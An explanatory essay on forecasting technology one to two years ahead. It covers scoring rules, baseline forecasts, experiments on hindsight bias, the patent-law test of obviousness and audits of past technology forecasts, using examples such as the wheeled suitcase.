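# Forecasting technology one to two years ahead, and why some advances look obvious only afterwards

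## What a one- to two-year forecast is, and three meanings of "obvious in hindsight"

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what machines and techniques will be able to do, how widely people will use them, and what effects they will have. Forecasts for the next one to two years are a small part of it. That period is short enough that people can check a forecast while they still remember it, but long enough for a fast-moving field such as artificial intelligence (AI) to change considerably. Forecasters at this range have expected too much of some advances and too little of others. An advance that hardly anyone expected often looks predictable a year after it arrives.

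### Horizons and questions

The *forecast horizon* is the time between making a forecast and judging it. A forecast made in January 2025 about December 2026 has a horizon of 23 months. AI researchers also use "horizon" for the length of tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled human. *Task horizon* is a clearer name for that quantity.

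*Resolution* means settling a forecast question by a rule fixed in advance. "Will any model score above 80% on this named test by 31 December, according to the test's public table?" includes such a rule, while "Will AI be much better at programming by the end of next year?" does not. Writing the rule can be harder than answering the question. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, mentions at least five competing definitions of "human-level" artificial general intelligence, and points out that even "automation" is hard to define. Portable music players gave people an alternative to concerts without automating them, so a question about the share of concerts that machines perform would have missed the change entirely.

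The programming question above is a *capability question*, which concerns what a system can do. Most capability questions refer to a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. An *impact question* concerns effects in the world, such as revenue, productivity, adoption or public concern. People who are confident about capability can be very cautious about impact. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers revised, cites a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues that included both kinds of question. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires somebody to deploy the machines.

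### Why a probability, and how to score it

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, hold that a forecast should be a probability distribution, a statement of how likely each possible outcome is. A single number leaves out the forecaster's uncertainty, which is most of what a planner needs to know. Two forecasters may both expect next year's best benchmark score to be 60%, but one would be astonished by anything outside 55 to 65%, while the other thinks 45% and 90% are quite possible. For a yes-or-no question, the distribution is just one probability. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: about a fifth of the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 20% occur. Anyone can be calibrated by quoting the long-run average every time, so Gneiting and Raftery also ask for sharpness, meaning distributions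 as narrow as calibration allows.

The oldest score in common use comes from the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a scheme that would give forecasters at the US Weather Bureau no reason for "playing the system", that is, for announcing something other than what they believed because it scored better. His answer was to square the gap between the probability and the outcome. In the form now usual for yes-or-no questions, with *p* for the stated probability and *o* for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), the Brier score is

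(*p* − *o*)²

and lower is better. A perfect forecast gets 0 and a perfectly wrong one gets 1. Brier himself added up the squares for "rain" and "no rain", so that his scale runs from 0 to 2, and a reader who compares Brier scores from two publications has to check which form each of them uses.

The logarithmic score, called log loss when lower is better, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Both scores are *proper*, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. Infinitely many scores are proper, as MacKay (2025) explains in *Who has the best probabilities?*, and they differ in how heavily they penalize a given mistake.

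To illustrate the difference, suppose an event happens after A gave it a 2% chance, B gave it 9%, and C, who thought the idea silly, gave it 0.1%.

| Forecaster | Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Log loss, event happens | Brier, no event | Log loss, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.960 | 3.91 | 0.0004 | 0.020 |
| B | 9% | 0.828 | 2.41 | 0.0081 | 0.094 |
| C | 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

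All three did badly on the Brier score, and their scores differ little. C thought the event twenty times less likely than A did, but scores only 0.038 worse because the Brier score cannot go above 1. On the log loss, C scores 3 points worse than A, and a forecaster D who had said 0% would have an infinite loss that no later success could offset. The two scores also differ in how many quiet questions, on which nothing happens and the lower probability scores better, it takes to make up for one surprise. C needs about 21 to draw level with B on the Brier score and about 48 on the log loss. A, whose 2% was less extreme, needs about 17 and 20, so the choice of score matters much less for A.

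Statisticians disagree about which treatment is right. *The problem with the Brier score* objects that people judge small probabilities by ratio, so that 0.1% and 2% are far apart, whereas the Brier score registers only the difference of 1.9 points. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) implies that, under the Brier score, a forecast of zero has a better expected result than any forecast more than twice the true probability. If the true chance of the invented event was 4%, somebody who called it impossible could expect to beat B. The same paper allows that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence does little harm. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the log score makes sense for a person who cares about telling very low probabilities from extremely low ones. Somebody who worries about abrupt advances in AI surely cares about that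 difference. Of the two large public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) records.

Pooling forecasts helps under either score. The average of A's and B's probabilities, 5.5%, has a Brier score of 0.893 and a log loss of 2.90, both a little better than the average of their separate scores. MacKay derives this result from the shape of proper scores, and it holds for any group of forecasters.

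Neither score can separate skill from luck on a few questions. MacKay considers a forecaster whose every probability is wrong by 10 percentage points, on questions that are close to coin tosses. This forecaster has about a 16% chance of beating a rival who knows the true probabilities over 100 questions, and about a 2% chance over 400. For two ordinary forecasters whose probabilities typically differ by 10 points, MacKay's rule of thumb is that a gap of less than 0.02 in their average Brier scores over 100 questions may well be chance. The same formula gives a threshold of 0.04 for 25 questions. MacKay credits luck for his own 0.002 win in his mathematics department's World Cup tournament, over a head of department who had copied the bookmakers. The problem is worse for AI forecasts because, as Sarma and colleagues complain, the field has few resolved forecasts of any kind.

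### Two simple rivals

A forecaster's score means little until it is compared with the score of a simple reference forecast. Brier's article includes ten real forecasts of rain that scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The forecaster had removed a little over half of that error. Meteorologists call this fraction a skill score. It is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that ties with the reference, and negative for one that does worse. Brier added that nobody knew the 30% beforehand. Someone working from past records might have said 20% every time and scored 0.44. The difference is small here, but a fair reference forecast should use only information available before the outcome.

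Technology has no equivalent of climate records, so forecasts are compared with two other baselines. The *no-change forecast* is the prediction that a quantity will stay at its present value. *Trend extrapolation* is the prediction that it will keep changing at its recent rate. Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 20% a year ago and is 40% today. The no-change forecast for next year is 40%. Trend extrapolation gives 60% if the score rises by another 20 points, or 55% if each year removes a quarter of the remaining errors, which fits the same history equally well. For two years ahead, the two extrapolations give 80% and about 66%. A fair comparison therefore requires choosing which trend to extend before the result is known.

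Gneiting and Raftery recommend a score that allows a fair comparison between these rivals' single numbers and a careful forecaster's distribution. It adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, such as whether the outcome is above 50% or above 51%. For a forecaster who names only one number, the score is the distance between that number and the outcome.

The no-change forecast is harder to beat than it looks, because most dramatic things do not happen in most years. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a large catastrophe, such as a pandemic, each year. On average, fifty years pass before one strikes, and until then the people who said "nearly zero" have a better record than the people who correctly said 2%. The table above, which uses invented numbers, shows that when the catastrophe does come, the Brier score penalizes "nearly zero" only slightly more than 2%, while the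 log loss penalizes it much more.

Forecasters can also go wrong about the present. Suppose someone relies on an old table and believes that the best score today is 30% when it is really 40%. She correctly expects a gain of 20 points, predicts 50%, and sees 60%. Her reasoning about progress was perfect, and her whole miss is *starting-point error*, the part of a forecast's error that comes from a wrong or outdated idea of the present value. In general

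outcome − forecast = (true start − believed start) + (actual change − predicted change)

and only the second bracket says anything about a person's grasp of how fast a technology moves. In a slow field the first bracket hardly matters. Over one year in a fast one it can be as large as the second.

### What is particular to 12 to 24 months

Error tends to grow with the horizon, and statisticians have measured by how much on past trends. A forecast for one to two years also differs in kind from a forecast for ten, because much of the work that will decide the outcome has already begun. Companies have ordered the chips, engineers are testing the methods, and some of the models that people will be using at the end of the period may be in training. Outsiders see only part of this work, so for some questions they are trying to find out what insiders already know as much as to predict what will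 happen. Sarma and colleagues name the leading AI laboratories as best placed to track how much AI is speeding up AI research, and consider outside guesses from indirect signals far less reliable.

But one to two years is long enough for a developer to release one or more new generations of models, so today's model is only a starting point. The same is true of today's benchmarks. According to the same report, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best systems score so close to full marks that their scores no longer distinguish them. If every system is near the maximum score when a 24-month question about a new benchmark ends, nobody learns whose estimate of the pace of progress was better.

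Sempere suspects that people who practise on short-range questions pick up the habit of thinking "things will change more slowly than you think", which helps their short-range forecasts but hurts their long-range ones. Nobody can say from first principles whether 18 months counts as short or long, and the answer presumably depends on the question.

### Wheels on a suitcase

A person who calls an advance obvious in hindsight may mean that it feels inevitable now that everyone knows it happened. They may instead mean that it was *foreseeable at the time*, so that a competent person using only what was public at that date could have given it a high probability. Or they may mean only that the idea is simple to state once somebody has stated it. People confuse these meanings, usually by mistaking the feeling of inevitability or the simplicity of the idea for evidence that the advance was foreseeable.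 The feeling is poor evidence because people who know an outcome tend to judge it more foreseeable than it was. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias* and have studied it in many experiments.

The wheeled suitcase is the favourite example of an invention that was obvious but came late. As the story goes, people had wheels for thousands of years and put a man on the moon before anyone thought of putting wheels on luggage. Time's *40 Years and Rolling* says, "Now, of course, it all seems so logical." It also reports that when Bernard Sadow, who usually gets the credit, tried to sell his wheeled suitcase to New York's department stores in 1970, every one of them turned him down and called him crazy.

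The idea was older than the story suggests. Hagley Museum and Library's *Unpacking the Baggage Behind America's Slow Acceptance of the Wheeled Suitcase* (2024) traces wheeled trunks to the first half of the nineteenth century, and a cylindrical trunk meant to be rolled along to 1867. Nebbs, in *Why did it take until the 1970s for wheeled luggage to appear*, found American patents or applications from 1925, 1945, 1947, 1949 and 1969. *The first suitcases with wheels*, on the collectors' site Retrowow, describes a wheeled suitcase on sale in Britain in 1963. People kept having this simple idea, but it was slow to gain acceptance. The journalist Katrine Marçal, in RNZ's *How good ideas are ignored in an economy built for men* (2021), blames ideas about gender for the delay. The Hagley curator agrees in part, saying that men thought it manly to carry a bag, but also that there were porters and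 carts. The designs were poor too: the inventors of the 1949 model complained that earlier ones were awkward to steer, and Sadow's own was top-heavy. Robert Plath, an airline pilot, moved the wheels to the short side and added a telescoping handle in a bag he patented in 1991, and flight crews made it fashionable.

Whether the wheeled suitcase was foreseeable depends on which event the forecast had to predict, which is the question of resolution raised earlier. Someone who predicted in 1969 that an American firm would be selling one within two years would have been right, but a prediction that most travellers would soon be pulling one would have been wrong by a decade or two. Someone who had predicted the breakthrough at each of the dates Nebbs found would have been wrong in 1925, 1945, 1947 and 1949.

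Showing that an advance was foreseeable requires evidence from before it happened. The best evidence is a probability published beforehand, on a question with a fixed rule for deciding the answer. It should be read alongside the same person's other forecasts, because among enough guessers someone will always be right. Without such a forecast, one can collect the facts that were public before the event and ask how often similar facts had led to success, counting the ideas that looked equally promising but failed. Another option is a *backtest*, which applies a forecasting method to data from before a cut-off date and checks whether it identifies the advance that later succeeded.

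Evidence of what people could have known has to be dated by its publication. Sadow's patent, *Rolling luggage* (Google Patents copy), clearly explains why the time had come for wheeled luggage. Porters no longer met travellers near the street, the new air terminals were huge, and handling baggage had become "perhaps the biggest single difficulty encountered by an air passenger". The argument is persuasive now, but Sadow filed the patent in February 1970 and the Patent Office did not publish it until April 1972. Before then, it is evidence only of what one inventor had noticed. To find out what a competent outsider could have known in 1970, one would have to look at passenger counts, airport plans and luggage cart sales.

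## Experiments on hindsight and on judging what was obvious

Anyone who asks what an outsider could have known about luggage in 1970 already knows that wheeled suitcases caught on. Psychologists have measured how knowing the outcome affects people's judgement. Typically they give two groups the same facts, tell only one group what happened, and ask both how likely that outcome was.

### The Gurkha war and the Nixon trips

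The standard design comes from the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of an article from 1975, gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One passage described the start of a war in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were few, but they were brave and fought on ground that suited them, and the British officers grew cautious only after some bad defeats. One group of students read this and divided 100% among four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same passage with one more sentence, which presented one of the outcomes as what had happened. Each of these groups got a different outcome, so three of the four read something false. The English-speaking students, 20 to a group, gave these average probabilities:

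| Outcome | Students told nothing | Students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four different events, which gave 24 comparisons like the four in the table. In all 24, students who were told an outcome gave it a higher probability than students who were told nothing. The difference ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8. Hardly anyone called the reported outcome certain. Being told an outcome also affected which facts students considered relevant. In a Hebrew-speaking class, students told of a British victory rated the relevance of the officers having learned caution late at 5.78 on a seven-point scale. Those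 told of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11, and those told nothing rated it 4.28.

A higher probability after the event is not always a mistake. Suppose someone draws balls from an urn with an unknown mix of colours and gets two red, two blue, and then another blue. Before the fifth draw, 50% was a fair estimate for blue. Afterwards it should be a little higher, because the draw was evidence about the urn. A student who hears that the British won may likewise learn something about colonial wars. But such learning cannot justify the higher probabilities in Fischhoff's second experiment, because he asked 80 students to answer as they would have done *without* knowing the outcome. On average they could not do so, and the reported outcomes still gained 9.2 points, which is not significantly less than the 10.8 in the first experiment. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed what uninformed students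 had answered, and the gain was 8.7 points. In the second experiment, 3 of the 16 reported outcomes gained nothing, and two of those came from the Gurkha passage.

In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested whether having made a prediction protects people against this. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students gave probabilities for fifteen possible events, such as a meeting with Mao or an agreement on a joint space programme. Two weeks to several months later, the researchers asked them, without warning, to recall those probabilities.

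About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, though the difference is only borderline statistically significant. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had. Other students, who had made no predictions and had to estimate what they would have said, showed much the same bias, so stating a probability beforehand had given little protection.

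Above all, the students forgot having been surprised. Their original predictions were fairly well calibrated except at the low end, where they thought that 10% of the events they had called impossible had happened, and 16% of those they had put at 5%. Of the events they remembered putting below 30%, very few had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth imagine a person who said 30% and remembers 50%. If the event happens, the real forecast has a Brier score of 0.49 and the remembered one 0.25, so grading herself from memory cuts her penalty by about half. She also draws the wrong lesson, resolving to be readier for events with a 50% chance when the one that surprised her was an event she had put at 30%.

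### How large the effect is

Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) pooled 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). If answers follow a bell curve, the typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't know it. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) reviewed 122 studies in *The hindsight bias*, reported a correlation of 0.17 and called the effect small. For groups of equal size, that correlation corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two reviews nearly agree.

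Guilbault and colleagues report that almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, produce larger hindsight effects than real events and case histories do. Judging whether a technical advance was foreseeable is much more like judging a case history, so the overall average may somewhat overstate the effect on such judgments.

Attempts to replicate the original experiment have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, had 890 participants repeat the version in which people try to ignore the outcome, and found an effect of 0.60. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists that success beside two failures, from 2024 and 2025. Both failed attempts also looked at depressive symptoms, and one concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. The large replication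 and the 95 pooled studies outweigh the two failures, and the bias is hardly in doubt. But the average effect is modest, and a given group judging a given event may not show the bias.

### Memory, inevitability and "I knew it"

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, separate three things that researchers had treated as one.

*Memory distortion* is misremembering one's own earlier judgement ("I said it would happen"). Sometimes people fail to retrieve the old answer. More often, learning the outcome has changed what they know, and facts that fit it have become easier to recall than facts that do not. In one experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, some people heard that a company's shares had risen and others that they had fallen, and each group thought mostly of reasons for the outcome it had heard.

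*Inevitability* is the belief that the event had to happen. It comes from explaining the event, and a better explanation makes it stronger. Roese and Vohs cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people looking ahead can see that many causes may lead to many outcomes, whereas people looking back start from the one outcome that occurred and trace a line of causes to it. A surprising event can therefore seem *more* inevitable than an ordinary one, but only to people who find a satisfying explanation for it. Technical breakthroughs are more prone to this than most events because their inventors publish explanations of why the method works.

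Roese and Vohs use *foreseeability* to mean the belief that one could have predicted an event oneself ("I knew it would happen"), whether or not the event was foreseeable at the time. One source of this belief is how easily reasons come to mind. People who had to list two reasons for what happened showed more bias than people who had to list ten, because two reasons are easier to think of and people mistake that ease for certainty. The effect disappeared when experimenters encouraged participants to attribute the ease or difficulty to something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room. Wanting the world to be orderly and wanting to look clever also affect the belief. After a setback they could have controlled, people tend to say that nobody could have seen it coming, while spectators of an election or a match say that they just knew.

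If this holds for technology, an executive whose company missed an advance and an outside commentator will give opposite accounts of how foreseeable it was, and neither account is good evidence. Roese and Vohs themselves call the evidence for separate levels sparse. The distinction is still useful, because a remedy for faulty memory may not make people less persuaded by a story that explains the outcome.

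### Mock jurors and inventions

Courts often have to judge what somebody should have foreseen. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked some people whether a city should take precautions against flood damage to a riverside property, and others whether it should have taken them. According to *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), only 24% of those who judged beforehand wanted the city to hire bridge tenders for the coming winter. Those who judged after the accident thought high water was significantly more likely, and far more of them thought the city should have hired the tenders.

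Patent law requires a judgment much closer to technology forecasting. In the United States, an inventor cannot patent something that "would have been obvious before the effective filing date" to a person of ordinary skill in the field, on the reasoning that obvious advances will arrive without the reward of a monopoly. The person deciding whether an invention was obvious has usually just read a full description of it.

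Gregory Mandel's *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006) reports what he calls the first experiments on hindsight bias in patent decisions. According to 271 Patent Blog's *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006), mock jurors read about fictitious inventions and judged whether a solution would have been obvious, but only some were told what the invention was. Those who weren't told were substantially more likely to call a solution non-obvious, and the gap was larger than researchers had reported for other legal judgements. People who knew of the invention and found it obvious were also more confident than people who judged without knowing. Deliberating as a jury did not help. Mandel infers from his own and earlier research that judges are as prone to the bias as jurors, and that patent examiners do only slightly better.

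Part of the gap may come from a difference between the two tasks. Jurors who don't know the invention have to imagine finding a solution, while jurors who know it only have to recognize that it is simple, which is easier. But the legal question is whether the solution would have been obvious to find, and jurors who judge by the simplicity of the finished idea don't answer it.

### The legal test, and what carries over to forecasting

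The Supreme Court set out the method in *Graham v. John Deere* (1966). A court establishes what earlier work contained, how the claimed invention differs from it, and how skilled an ordinary practitioner was. Then it decides whether the invention was obvious. Mandel complains in *A Nonobvious Comparison* that neither Congress nor the courts have ever defined "obvious", so courts have no rule for making that decision from the facts.

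The appeals court that hears patent cases had tried to limit hindsight with a stricter rule, looking for some teaching, suggestion or motivation that would have led a skilled person to combine the known parts. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), a case about an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor, the Supreme Court rejected a rigid use of this rule. It also accepted that an invention might be obvious because it was "obvious to try". The justices warned about hindsight (quoted in Schachtman Law's *Hindsight Bias*), but Mandel had already found that such warnings do not work. Mandel's *Patently Non-Obvious II* had also tested the two legal methods and found that the Graham steps did not remove the bias. Contrary to its critics' claims, the suggestion rule did not cause wrong decisions, but Mandel could not confirm its supporters' claim that it reduced hindsight.

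Court statistics show that the legal standard for obviousness is loose. Holte and Sichelman (2019), in *Cycles of Obviousness*, found that judges called patents obvious substantially more often after KSR, especially in the trial courts. Mandel's later count suggests that the courts moved back towards their earlier practice after the 2011 patent reform, and that decision-makers in similar positions disagreed strikingly often. Some of these changes may reflect a different mix of cases. Even so, a finding of obviousness evidently depends partly on the standard the judge is told to apply. Commentators are given no standard, so their judgements of what was obvious must depend partly on whichever one they happen to use.

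Parts of the legal test work well for judging technical advances. The *person of ordinary skill at the filing date* is close to the competent person in the definition of "foreseeable at the time". The fixed date is the most valuable part, because it makes people disregard everything published later. But a patent court asks whether a skilled person *could* have arrived at the invention, while a forecaster has to say whether anybody *will*, and by when. The early patents on wheeled luggage are relevant only to the first question.

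Before KSR, the appeals court held that an idea that was obvious to try counted as obvious only if a skilled person would also have reasonably expected it to succeed. Many research ideas are obvious to try, but most of them fail or help very little, and nobody looks back on those as things everyone should have seen coming. The forecaster's task is to estimate how likely such an idea is to succeed.

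Courts can also look at signs outside the invention, and these vary a lot in their value for judging an advance:

- **Failure of others** is the strongest, because attempts leave dated traces. If capable people with the same public knowledge tried and failed, the solution was probably hard to find. The failures have to be recent, though. An attempt that failed because parts or computing were too expensive says little about the prospects once they are cheap. Many failures also go unpublished.
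- **Long-felt need** counts against the idea that the answer was lying in plain sight, since people wanted it and did not have it. It is nearly useless for timing, because a need can go unmet for a century. It may say more about how fast people will adopt a solution that works.
- **Disbelief among experts** comes closest to a recorded forecast. The department-store buyers who turned Sadow down in 1970 were stating a view about the market before anyone knew the answer. But people remember these dismissals because the product later succeeded, and nobody kept a list of the bad luggage that the same buyers rightly refused.
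- **Commercial success** is the weakest. It comes after the event, so it is itself outcome knowledge, and it may owe more to marketing or fashion than to the idea.

Mandel found that hearing this kind of outside evidence did not remove his mock jurors' bias. Even informative evidence can fail to change the judgment of someone who already knows the answer, which is a reason to decide in advance how much weight each piece of evidence will get.

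### Do the remedies work?

Telling people about hindsight bias is the easiest remedy, but it has a poor record. Fischhoff's students could not ignore the outcome when asked to, and instructions modelled on those given to real juries did not help Mandel's participants. 271 Patent Blog reports that a blunter approach had worked in a different kind of lawsuit, where jurors showed less bias when the defence lawyer said that the other side wanted them to be "Monday morning quarterbacks". The same approach did not reduce bias in judgments of obviousness.

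*Listing reasons for the opposite outcome* works better. Roese and Vohs call it consistently effective. In one study they describe, physicians read a patient's symptoms and then learned the correct diagnosis. Those who first had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been true showed less bias, though still some. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff's 1977 experiments on how people judge the results of scientific studies are part of the same line of work. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records a successful replication of the first experiment, with 608 people and an effect of 0.40. The replication tested only the bias, not the remedy.

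The evidence here conflicts. Guilbault and colleagues found that studies which tried to reduce hindsight bias did not report smaller effects than other studies. But the studies they compared differ in many other ways, and they pooled all the remedies researchers had tried, so several useless remedies could hide a good one. The physicians' study is better evidence for the remedy it tested, because it compared people who had the same cases. That remedy can also backfire. A person who struggles to think of ten ways things might have gone differently may conclude that they could not have. Roese and Vohs advise stopping at two or three.

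Someone asking whether an advance was obvious could therefore write down two other approaches that looked promising at the time and how each might have succeeded. This also helps them consider what people would now be saying if the successful approach had stalled, a question people rarely ask.

Expertise does not reliably protect against hindsight bias. A 1991 review found less bias among people familiar with the task, but a 2004 review that defined expertise more tightly found no relation between expertise and bias.

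*Written records made beforehand* fully correct memory distortion, as long as people look at them. Fischhoff and Beyth's students had filled in a questionnaire, but it did not help because they later had to recall their answers from memory. The Gurkha experiment showed that people also revise which facts they think were important, so a useful record includes not only a probability but also the forecaster's reasons and what she thought would change her mind. No record can help with a question that nobody thought to ask, and the most surprising advances often involve such questions. Records also don't remove the feeling that an outcome was inevitable, so a forecaster who reads that she gave it a 15% chance may still decide that she missed something obvious.

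To prevent hindsight bias, Mandel prefers that the decision-maker see the problem and the earlier work, judge whether a solution would be obvious, and only then see the invention. 271 Patent Blog (2006) calls this the most viable solution for now, though not a perfect one. It is hard to arrange outside a courtroom because few experts are unaware of their field's famous successes. It is much easier with obscure advances, or with people from a neighbouring field who have the relevant skill but have not followed the news.

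People can use hindsight before an event by imagining that it has already happened. A team planning a project, for example, supposes that a year has passed and the project has failed, and then explains why. Advocates usually cite a 1989 article by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, and they often say it found a 30% gain in people's ability to correctly identify the reasons for future outcomes. That figure is unverified and should not be used as evidence in an argument about forecasting. Experimenters can quickly count the reasons people give, but giving more reasons does not make a probability more accurate. Experimenters can check whether the reasons were correct only after the events have happened, and often not even then.

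Explaining an outcome makes it feel inevitable, so a forecaster who vividly imagines that a breakthrough has happened may think it more likely than she should. The exercise looks safer if she uses it to search for overlooked causes, once imagining success and once imagining failure, and writes down the probability separately.

### Inflated, but by how much?

These experiments compare what people say with and without the answer. They do not measure how much a well-informed person could have known, so they do not show that the outcomes were unforeseeable.

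How much people exaggerate their foresight is a separate question from how much they could have foreseen. In Fischhoff's experiment, students who had not been told the results gave the true outcomes of the events in his four passages probabilities of 34%, 11%, 34% and 27%. The average is about 27%, hardly better than the 25% they would have got by dividing the chances equally. The students could therefore foresee almost nothing from 150 words, and those who were told the outcome and thought they "would have known" it were wrong. But the events were unfamiliar, and the students could not look anything up. A British officer in Nepal might have done much better. The Nixon predictions came from students who followed the news, and most of those were reasonably well calibrated. These students had some foresight, but they remembered having more than they did.

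The increase ranged from under 4 points to over 23, so it would also be wrong to subtract 10.8 points from every claim that something was obvious. Measured in odds, the increase was largest for the outcomes that had seemed least likely. Hindsight judgements therefore deserve the largest discount when they concern advances that nearly everyone had dismissed.

A good forecast may be possible even when an invention is correctly found to be non-obvious. Mandel's participants judged particular solutions. Someone who doesn't know which solution will succeed may still have grounds to expect that one will, because a measured quantity has been improving for years through a series of unpredicted tricks.

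## Statistical tests of extrapolating technology trends

The best-known technology trend is the growth in the number of transistors on a computer chip. Gordon Moore predicted that the number would double every two years, and for decades it roughly did, although nobody could have listed in advance the inventions that kept it going. But people remember Moore's law because it worked, and a fair test of extrapolation also has to count the trends that broke. Some researchers have checked old published forecasts against what happened. Others have mechanically extended the trends in old price records from many past dates and measured the errors.

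### Audits of published forecasts

One large audit of forecasts began as a contract for the US Department of Defense, which wanted a record of past accuracy to compare new forecasting methods against. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes the report that Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, an analytics contractor, delivered in 2012. The team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 university, company and government documents. They judged 2,092 of these specific enough to assess and checked 1,055 against later evidence. Mullins and three other researchers also wrote the journal article on the project, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*.

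Each forecast named a year in which an event would happen. According to Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, a forecast succeeded if the event came within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the named year. About 38 to 39% of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, and 14% at longer ones.

By that count, forecasts for one to five years ahead did no better than forecasts for six to ten. But the allowed error grows with the horizon. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 succeeded if the event came from 2007 to 2013, while one made in 2000 for 2002 had to be right to within about seven months. Equal success rates therefore mean that the short-range forecasts missed by much less time. They also mean that most dated forecasts for the next year or two missed by more than a few months.

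Fye and colleagues coded nine attributes of each forecast, such as the maturity of the technology and the type of publication, and found that only the horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a numerical trend, did best. More of the events that experts predicted had happened at all, but experts were worse at predicting when, and forecasting 12 to 24 months ahead is mostly a matter of timing. Forecasters were as likely to date events too late as too early.

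None of this shows that a forecaster would improve by switching to a quantitative method. People extrapolate when they have a series of numbers, and the timing of a technology with a long measured record may be easier to predict by any method. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) similarly criticizes nearly all such studies because they were not designed to separate the causes of accuracy.

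He also has more basic complaints. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that automation would have progressed by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and nobody can say whether a program that passes IQ tests and does nothing else would count. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. For a 1967 prediction of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, researchers found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which covered only people aged 15 and over. Auditors have to drop the vague forecasts, which makes the remaining sample unrepresentative. In the 2012 audit, however, the team dropped only 187 forecasts for vagueness, but left out another 1,037 because it did not verify them. Leaving those out probably makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were. Events that happen tend to leave records, whereas it is hard to document that something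 never happened, so the unverified half may well contain more failures than the verified half.

The forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and the auditors rarely had a simple baseline to compare them with. A 38% success rate would be excellent for long shots but poor for safe bets. New Space Economy reports that six of the eight methods in the 2012 audit beat a theoretical random guess, but Muehlhauser does not find the study's model of random guessing convincing. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he worked for, then funded a follow-up by Mullins, which appeared in 2018. The researchers registered their plan in advance and aimed to check at least 400 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. Muehlhauser also found that study hard to learn from, for some of the same reasons.

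Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more favorable result. They collected predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, from sources as different as a think-tank report and an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer, and reduced them to 81 statements. Ten senior Army scientists judged the statements in their own fields, with partial credit allowed, and Kott and Perconti describe the overall accuracy as "quite high". These forecasts looked 20 to 30 years ahead, yet Fye and colleagues found 14% success for forecasts beyond ten years.

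Kott and Perconti's results depend mostly on how they scored predictions. They counted a prediction as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in a technologically developed country had tested a complete system, put one on sale, or used one even experimentally. A technology that arrived in 2003 therefore passed, whereas the 30% rule, which allows a timing error of 30% of the forecast's length, would have failed a 1995 forecast for 2020 if the technology had come before the middle of 2012. They also left out vague statements and rewrote hedged ones ("possible, if research succeeds") as flat assertions. They tested whether forecasters could name technologies that somebody would eventually build, which is of little help to a planner who needs to know what will exist in 18 months.

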